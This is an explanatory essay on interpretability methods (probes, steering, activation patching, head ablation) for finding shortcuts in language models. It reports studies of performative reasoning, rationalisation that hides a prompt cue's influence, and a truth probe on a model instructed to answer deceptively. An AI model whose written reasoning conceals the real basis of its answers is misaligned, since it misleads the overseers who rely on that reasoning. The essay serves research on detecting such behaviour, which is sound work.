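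A real residual stream has thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred replies, training can usually find a w that separates the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights helps, but the main check is to test the probe on held-out replies to questions that are not in the training set. If the same question appears in both sets, with B suggested in training and C in testing, the probe may do well just by recognising the question.

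Probes are usually scored by AUROC. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three replies that use the shortcut and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that don't. The shortcut reply scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A probe with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If 2% of replies use the shortcut, and a threshold catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest, about 86% of the flagged replies will be false alarms.

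### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task instead of reading something the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every "dog" might count as a verb and every "run" as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise which word has which tag.

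A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its *selectivity*. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the hidden-layer probe did nearly as well on the random tags, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorised less, but still a good deal.

Low selectivity can come from the model's representation rather than the probe. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method was selective. A random tag still depends on the word, and the activations contain information about which word it is, so they can help with the control task too.

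A control can test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before but breaks any other link between state and label. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

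A probe for the professor's suggestion might likewise detect that a question is hard, since a model probably switches answers more often when it is unsure. Shuffling the labels among questions of similar difficulty would show how much of the probe's score comes from difficulty alone.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Researchers commonly train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test set, that score will tend to be too high, because chance probably helped the best layer win. Suppose none of a model's 30 layers contains the property, and the test set has 50 replies of each kind. Each probe's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06, and the best of the 30 would average about 0.62 if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice. Researchers can avoid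 the problem by choosing the layer on a separate validation set and using the test set only once.

The best layer also depends on the measure. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's probes may be more accurate simply because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

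The choice of token can matter even more when the reasoning is long. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful response. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Probes that combined all the tokens, by taking the largest value in each dimension of a learned representation, averaged 0.925. Single-token readings changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token the researchers read. Their method also combines several layers in one probe, so there is no need to pick the best layer.

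### The answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its activations before the model wrote any reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question, about anachronisms, logical deductions, acceptable behaviour and plausible statements about sports. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a linear probe read the residual stream at the colon. They varied whether option A or B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

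They set w to the difference between average activations, using 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, the task where a chain of thought helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, got 65.4% of those questions right without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one. A probe should do worse if the model works out the answer as it writes.

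Cox and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the test questions, so their reported scores are somewhat inflated. But with 500 test questions, the best of 30 probes that guessed at random would score only about 0.55 on average, so this selection cannot explain scores near 1.

The results for anachronisms suggest that the probe doesn't work just by detecting the right answer, which the model usually gives. Gemma 2 2B was right on 77.2% of these questions, so a probe that detected only the right answer would predict the model's answer with an AUROC of roughly 0.77. The actual AUROC was 0.997, so the probe must have picked up something that also predicted the model's mistakes.

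When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models could apparently rely on their early answer without reasoning, but contrary reasoning could override it.

As in the times-table example, the early answer may not be a shortcut. The experiments include no cue, so they give evidence about when the answer formed, but not about whether it formed for a bad reason.

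### Steering towards a wrong answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token after the prompt. They chose the sign that pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

Steering along w often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering along the random vectors in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because the random vectors disturbed them less. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will change its answer about 50% of the time, so flipping half of the answers would not be impressive in itself. The effect of the random vectors levelled off near 50%.

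The flipped replies often contained bad reasoning of two kinds. In *confabulation*, the model invents a premise that supports the wrong answer. One model called a statement about sports plausible after writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. In a question about a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit, another model restated that limes are the cheapest and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

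GPT-5-mini sorted the replies into these categories, using "hallucination" for replies that had both faults. In a random sample of 200 classified replies, it labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It mistakenly labelled the other five as sound, although every reply in the sample had reached a wrong answer. When it classified the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

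Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is evidence against a general collapse in reasoning, because a model must still reason fairly well to choose a falsehood that supports its conclusion. This seems right for the Messi reply. The argument is less convincing for the results as a whole, because hallucination was the largest category in the sample and became more common as steering got stronger. One hallucinated reply included the invented word "choyevness".

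They also argue that non-entailment shows that the direction affects the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they steered the tokens of the final answer too, so the steering may simply have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely there. As they acknowledge, stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate these explanations.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three model families. It locates a "correctness direction" at the end of each answer option, and steering along it makes the models confabulate reasoning for the chosen option. This kind of reasoning was less common on step-by-step maths questions, which is consistent with the weaker probes for logical deduction.

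The steering results did not carry over well to GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues could still predict its answers about anachronisms from early activations with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors. The steering experiment therefore gave no evidence that the model depended on those activations.

### Motivated reasoning

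Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on replies to cued questions from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The cue was an expert's suggestion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or an answer the model had supposedly already given. The models always generated the most likely next token, so random sampling could not have changed an answer. Nearly every reply fitted one of three labels.

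| Label | Answer without the cue | Suggested option | Answer with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | D | B | B |
| Resistant | D | B | D |
| Aligned | B | B | B |

Someone who sees only the cued reply cannot tell from its answer whether the reply is motivated or aligned. For the expert and metadata cues, the researchers also discarded replies whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the probes had to work on replies that did not openly acknowledge the cue.

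Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes could predict which replies would be motivated, with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated replies from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the finished reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though by a smaller margin for Llama.

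These were mostly non-linear probes, which generally beat linear ones, especially before the reasoning began. The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gave the probes an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the model under test, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that was given a description of the cue. A stronger model might extract more from the same text.

A probe could predict many of the motivated replies by measuring the model's uncertainty rather than the influence of the cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked each question once with each option as the suggestion, and a model that is unsure of the answer will probably follow more of those suggestions. They did not intervene on the activations, and they leave open whether the features their probes use cause the model to switch.

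They also trained probes to identify which option the cue had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 20% or 25%. Accuracy was high even for replies in which the model had not followed the suggestion, so the activations contained the suggested option whether or not it had decided the answer.

When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions accompanied by an expert's suggestion, this probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin propose that the model returns to the suggestion as it approaches its answer. They may be right, but low accuracy at one token in the middle does not show that the suggestion had stopped affecting the reasoning, because attention can bring information from the prompt to any later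 token.

### "Reasoning Theater"

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Linear probes on single tokens partway through the reasoning predicted the final answer at close to chance. *Attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token written so far, predicted it more accurately.

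They compared the probes with two other ways of predicting the answer. One interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The other had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and report whether the model had indicated an answer. They call reasoning *performative* if the model is already confident of its answer internally but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

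To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer. A difference near zero means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a set of mostly general-knowledge questions, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers report results from the best layer, but they found the same pattern by interrupting the model, which needs no probe.

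In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave the model's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

The remaining reasoning can still matter after the probe becomes confident, however. In another example, about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model considered how Python 3 differs, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Such reversals can't have been very common on MMLU, since stopping the reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

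The researchers also looked at the points where a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. They write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in replies with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a weaker pattern. Replies where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout still had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other replies. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in confidence in some settings and precede them in others.

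### Information that a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. They studied BERT, which predicts words from their context, and removed grammatical properties from its last layer in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that this probe can no longer read anything from them.
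3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing directions can do damage regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The results below are for sentences in which BERT could see every word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
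|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

The start of a phrase was the clearest example of a property that a probe could detect but BERT did not seem to need. The probe was 85.1% accurate, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label, yet removing the property made BERT very slightly better at predicting words. Part of speech was much more important, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of removal, though a correlation would be hard to detect with so few properties.

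The table is only weak evidence that the grammatical relation is the most important property. To erase this property, the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the missing property and retrained the final layer. Performance recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had removed other useful information too. A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found the original removal method worse than two alternatives that were more precise. Random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, but never did more damage than the alternatives.

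Redundant copies or parallel routes can also hide a model's use of a property (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task and the layer.

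In *activation patching*, a researcher takes the part of the activations that a probe reads on one prompt, copies it into the model's run on another prompt, and checks whether the output changes to match the first. Unlike removal, which tests whether the model needs the information in that place, patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### The features behind a truth probe

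Even if removing a probe's direction changes the output, the probe's weights may poorly indicate what causes the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma 2 9B true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively and had it respond "True" or "False". An existing probe for separating true statements from false ones had an AUROC of 0.98 on these prompts at layer 20.

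They chose this probe over logistic regression because it has no penalty strength to set. Logistic regression classified at least 98% of its training examples correctly at every penalty strength they tried, but the features with the largest weights changed with the strength. Only about four of the top 30 features without a penalty remained in the top 30 under the strongest penalty. Probes with nearly the same accuracy can therefore lead to quite different explanations.

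To break the probe's direction into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present in a given prompt. They ranked the features in two ways:

Probe alignment: |w·dᵢ|

Gradient sensitivity: average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False)

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Probe alignment measures how much the probe's reading changes when a feature becomes slightly more active. Gradient sensitivity measures how much the same increase changes the model's preference for "True".

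The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is well above chance, which would give 0.61 shared features in the top 100.

The researchers then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output.

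Removing shared features still flipped more answers than removing probe-only features when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Removing more features did not always flip more answers. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

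Further comparisons on sets of 16 features, along with the probe's whole direction, help to explain the result.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features with the highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
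| Features with the highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe did find something that affects the output. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the features with the largest probe weights were responsible.

A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but hardly ever active. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1, while another has an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 4. They add 0.09 and 1.2 to the probe's reading, so the less aligned feature contributes far more. The researchers chose their best small set of features using both alignment and activation, and removing it had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. Only three of its 16 features were also in the set chosen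 by alignment alone.

Removing 16 shared features did not make the model more truthful. Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 statements. Even so, about 12% of its "True" answers flipped, compared with about 4% of its "False" answers.

Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so roughly 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the facts are. The features they found control the answer in one model, at one layer and on one task, but removing them did not remove the deception. Using a probe to suppress a shortcut, for instance by penalising the probe's reading during training, could likewise change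 the answers without making the model rely on better reasons.

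## Tracing shortcuts to words and attention heads

Attribution methods work backwards from a model's output to estimate which words the information about a shortcut came from and which components passed it on. A probe doesn't show either of these.

### Scoring words

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Let xᵢ be the embedding of word i, which is the vector that represents the word when it enters the model, and let f be the model's score for "positive". The gradient gᵢ measures how quickly f changes when xᵢ changes slightly. Three common scores for a word are:

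Gradient norm: ‖gᵢ‖

Gradient times input: gᵢ · xᵢ

Occlusion: f(whole review) − f(review with word i masked)

These scores can disagree. If x = (2, −1) and g = (0.5, 1), the gradient norm is about 1.12, but gradient times input is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0. They differ because the norm measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the embedding, while gradient times input estimates how much the embedding contributes compared with a vector of zeros.

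*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from BERT. In one film review, the word "eastwood" had the highest gradient norm of any word and the lowest gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have taken the first score as support or the second as evidence against it.

To find out which scores to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts in three datasets of reviews and online comments. They added new tokens that determined the label, then trained models on a mix of ordinary and altered texts. These models scored close to 100% on test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered and could check whether each method ranked them at the top.

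The gradient norm worked very well on BERT. In seven of nine settings, at least 99% of the top-ranked tokens were the planted ones, and the lowest figure was 87%. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, the figure was only about 50% in six of the nine settings. Gradient times input worked better on the LSTM than on BERT. It always found a single planted token in the LSTM, but its precision for BERT was between 29% and 59%.

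A score that worked on a simple shortcut could fail on a harder one. When the planted token determined the label only if a second token was also present, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 100% to 35% on long film reviews. Small choices in computing a score also mattered, since averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length brought precision below 50%. These results come from small classifiers and a single training run per setting, so we can't tell from them which score is best for a current language model.

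Even a correct ranking doesn't show the rule the model applies. In one planted shortcut, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. Highlighting both tokens would not reveal that their order mattered.

Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is very confident, even for a word that helped make it confident. *Integrated gradients* is designed to correct for this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but the result depends on which input is chosen as neutral. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it can miss a word whose meaning another word repeats. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", masking only one of them may barely change the model's output.

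Tracing a generated explanation back to input words raises further difficulties. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores for the log-probability of a single generated token, but an explanation contains many tokens. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), noise can accumulate when researchers compute gradient scores across many generation steps. Masking words can also produce incoherent text unlike the training data, and the model may react to the incoherence rather than to the missing words.

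### A worked patching example

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can test components as well as words. For example, a toy classifier might have two attention heads. The name head reads the actor's name, and the content head reads the rest of the review. Their outputs add up to L, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative".

The review calls the actor's performance dull. In training, Actor A's name usually went with positive labels and Actor B's with negative ones.

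| Run | Name head | Content head | L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 3 | −1 | 2 | Positive |
| Actor B | −1 | −1 | −2 | Negative |
| Actor B, with the name head's output copied from A | 3 | −1 | 2 | Positive |
| Actor B, with the content head's output copied from A | −1 | −1 | −2 | Negative |
| Actor A, with the name head set to zero | 0 | −1 | −1 | Negative |

The patching effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied output restores:

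effect = (L_patched − L_B) / (L_A − L_B)

This is (2 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 1 for the name head and 0 for the content head, even though the content head lowers L in every run. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, and here only the name differs. A researcher would have to change "dull" to "superb" to find the content head.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from A to B restores a component and tests whether it is sufficient to produce the positive label, while copying from B to A disrupts the component and tests whether the label depends on it. If the label requires both of two heads, restoring one has no effect, but disrupting either one does. If either head is enough, restoring one produces the label, and disrupting only one has no effect.

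Backup heads, which take over when another component fails, are a milder version of the second case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. If the toy model had such a backup, setting the name head to zero for Actor A would remove 3 from L, and the backup would restore 2.1. L would fall from 2 to 1.1, the label would stay positive, and the name head would look less than a third as important as it is.

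A patch can also recover more than 100% of the original behaviour, because some heads lower the score of the answer that the rest of the model raises. Restoring only the heads that raise it leaves out this opposing effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem for judging how much of a mechanism a researcher has found.

The choice of metric also matters. The logit difference is generally preferred because it registers partial effects that don't change the model's answer. But if the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, any damage that makes it less certain will improve the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, also found that changing the metric or how the prompt is corrupted could lead to different interpretations.

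Ordinary patching lets the copied activations affect everything later in the model. *Path patching* limits the effect to one receiving component, which helps show whether two components interact directly or through a third. Such tests provide strong causal evidence, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that they require a lot of computation.

### Switching off a head

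Head ablation is simpler because it needs only one prompt. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention patterns to identify heads that may matter, then ablating those heads to test whether they do.

However, it is easy to ablate the wrong thing by zeroing a value after the layer has mixed the heads' outputs. A transformer layer joins these outputs and then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix gives their sum and difference, (4, 2). Setting the first head's output to zero before mixing gives (1, −1), but setting the first entry to zero after mixing gives (0, 2), where the 2 still depends on both heads.

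*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this mistake in an existing piece of code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The mistaken and corrected methods gave almost unrelated estimates of each head's importance (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

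Accuracy was also a poor measure of the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying task right, so removing an important head could still change few answers. It got 0% on an arithmetic task, so accuracy could not fall any further. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could change on both tasks.

With the corrected method, Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, far more than removing a random head (0.029) or another head from the same layers (0.051).

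But the heads might have been important for almost any task. When Huang compared their effects on copying and arithmetic, the evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Huang also notes that setting a head to zero creates activations that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the effect.

### Head-based Token Attribution

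Eshuijs et al. (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts that they could control, with a known effect on the predicted label. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar premature commitment in chains of thought, but Eshuijs et al. could connect it to particular heads.

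Their method, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA), traces these intermediate decisions back to words in the input. The structure of an attention head makes such tracing possible, because its output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads. Let aᵢ be the attention weight on position i, vᵢ the vector that the head takes from there, and d the direction that favours "positive" over "negative". Ignoring any later processing, the head's push towards "positive" is:

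Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · d)

Each position contributes one term to this sum, so the terms can serve as scores for the words. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the actor's name, where vᵢ · d is 4, and a weight of 0.1 on "dull", where it is −3. The name contributes 2.8 and "dull" contributes −0.3. An attention map would show only the weights, not the opposite signs of the two contributions.

A high score for the name may come partly from its context, because in later layers the vector at the name's position contains information that earlier heads brought from other words. The sum also doesn't explain why the head attended so strongly to the name, a limitation it shares with the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

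Eshuijs et al. report that HTA detected shortcuts effectively and that switching off the responsible heads allowed targeted mitigation. Judging such an intervention requires checking that accuracy rises on reviews where the name conflicts with the writer's opinion and stays about the same on clean reviews, which contain no planted shortcut. If the heads also help the model recognise praise and criticism, switching them off could raise accuracy on the conflicting reviews but lower it on the clean ones.

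Planting the names lets researchers check the method, but it also makes the task easier than finding an unknown shortcut. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* provides evidence only about shortcuts in answers, because the model chooses a label and writes no explanation to compare them with.

Researchers have found similar heads for a shortcut that nobody planted. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), open-weight models made mistakes such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation usually weakened the models' preference for the wrong word, so some part of the network seemed to process "cannot" correctly. Ablating some attention modules largely restored the expected preference. The researchers traced the bias in those modules to pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of general text.

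### DECOY

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, combined probes and head ablation in a study of physics questions. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of four prompts. The prompts in each family differ only in one detail, which never changes the correct answer. For instance, one question asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a given mass and speed, and also states the area of the laboratory floor.

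A computer algebra program verifies that the varying quantity in each family of questions does not affect the right answer. For most families, it solves the relevant equation for the answer and checks that the quantity does not appear in the solution. A change in the model's behaviour therefore can't be a reasonable response to a change in the right answer, a possibility that cue experiments often leave open. Nobody has yet checked whether physicists reading the questions would also find the details irrelevant.

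DECOY measures the model's confidence in the correct answer, not whether its written explanation is faithful or mentions the irrelevant detail. That confidence can change even when the answer doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the study's main model, correctly gave the kinetic energy as 36 joules for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to that answer was about 2.8 times as high for the smallest area as for the largest.

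Let x₀ be the first prompt in a family, x₁ to x₃ the others and y* the correct answer. The family's *sensitivity* is the largest drop in log-probability from the first prompt:

S = max over j of [log p(y* | x₀) − log p(y* | xⱼ)]

A model that ignored the detail would have S = 0. The researchers counted a family as sensitive if S was at least 0.5 nats (natural-log units), meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. They chose this threshold before training any probes.

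#### How often confidence changed

Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families that the researchers labelled, or 50.0%. The rate depended on the kind of detail.

| What varies | Families labelled | Sensitive | Average S |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity, such as a wall temperature | 35 | 12 (34.3%) | 0.515 |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53 (53.0%) | 1.330 |
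| The units of a quantity that the question is about | 5 | 5 (100%) | 9.022 |

The last group doesn't really test irrelevant details. One of its questions asks for a power in watts and gives it as either 200 W or 0.2 kW, so the model has to read the quantity and may have to convert it. Excluding this group hardly changes the overall result, with Qwen sensitive on 65 of the remaining 135 families (48.1%).

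Some of the largest effects occurred when an irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one family, the model had to calculate the torque on system A, which is 6.928 N·m, while the prompt also gave the torque on an unconnected system B.

| Torque on system B | Qwen's answer | Log-probability of the correct answer | Drop from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | −45.531 | – |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.562 | 10.031 |
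| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.000 | −0.531 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.469 | 0.938 |

This family has a sensitivity of 10.03, one of the highest in the study, but the number is hard to interpret. Qwen answered wrongly every time, and even on the first prompt it gave the correct answer a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so the drop compares two probabilities that are both practically zero. When system B's torque was 6.9, the model's answer was closer to the truth than on any other prompt. S measures how the probability of one exact answer changed, which can differ from how much worse the model's answers became.

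Closeness to the answer was also a poor general predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.074 across 100 families. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the effect is concentrated in a few near matches.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 22.9% of the same families, and Llama and Qwen were both sensitive on only 25 families. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) was sensitive on 27.1%. The researchers scored this model's answers immediately after the prompt, before any reasoning, so the rate may not hold when the model reasons first.

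#### Predicting sensitivity

Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a family was sensitive. Its input was Qwen's layer 18 activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the family's four versions. They tested the probe on 135 families, holding out each in turn and training on the rest, and compared it with several other predictors.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
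| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the model's outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Text of the chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Language model acting as a judge | 0.480 |

The entropy baseline is a small classifier that measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Its AUROC was 0.033 below the probe's, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.074 to 0.141. This interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that reading the activations is better than measuring uncertainty. The probe's probabilities had a slightly lower squared error (0.204 against 0.214), but at a threshold that flagged 10% of stable families, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones, while the entropy baseline missed 64.3%.

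The correctness probe did as well as the sensitivity probe even though it was not trained on sensitivity, which suggests that much of the signal comes from difficulty. Difficulty may not explain all of it, because the sensitivity probe still had an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that correctness could explain.

The researchers also chose layer 18 because it had the best score of the 28 layers, which probably inflates the result somewhat. 71% of the test families shared a type of template with families in the training data. A probe with fixed weights had an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 new families, but only 0.667 and about 0.69 when the researchers analysed the two kinds of question separately. The higher overall figure came partly from the probe telling the two kinds apart.

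#### Switching off four heads

To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues chose 20 families in which an irrelevant quantity had the same units as the answer and Qwen was strongly sensitive. They switched off heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 in layer 16 while the model read the prompt, then measured the sensitivity again. They report the *normalised recovery*:

R = (S_before − S_after) / S_before

R is 0 if the intervention did nothing and 1 if the irrelevant detail no longer lowers the model's confidence. Switching off the four heads gave an average recovery of 1.870 (95% interval 1.560 to 2.198), so it overcorrected. For a family with an original drop of 4 nats, a recovery of 1.870 would turn the drop into a rise of about 3.5 nats, so the model would still be responding to a detail it should ignore.

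The researchers also report an average recovery of 0.969 with each family's recovery capped at 1. This average shows that the original drop disappeared in nearly every case, but the cap hides the reversal. Their definition of sensitivity also hides it because it counts only drops in confidence.

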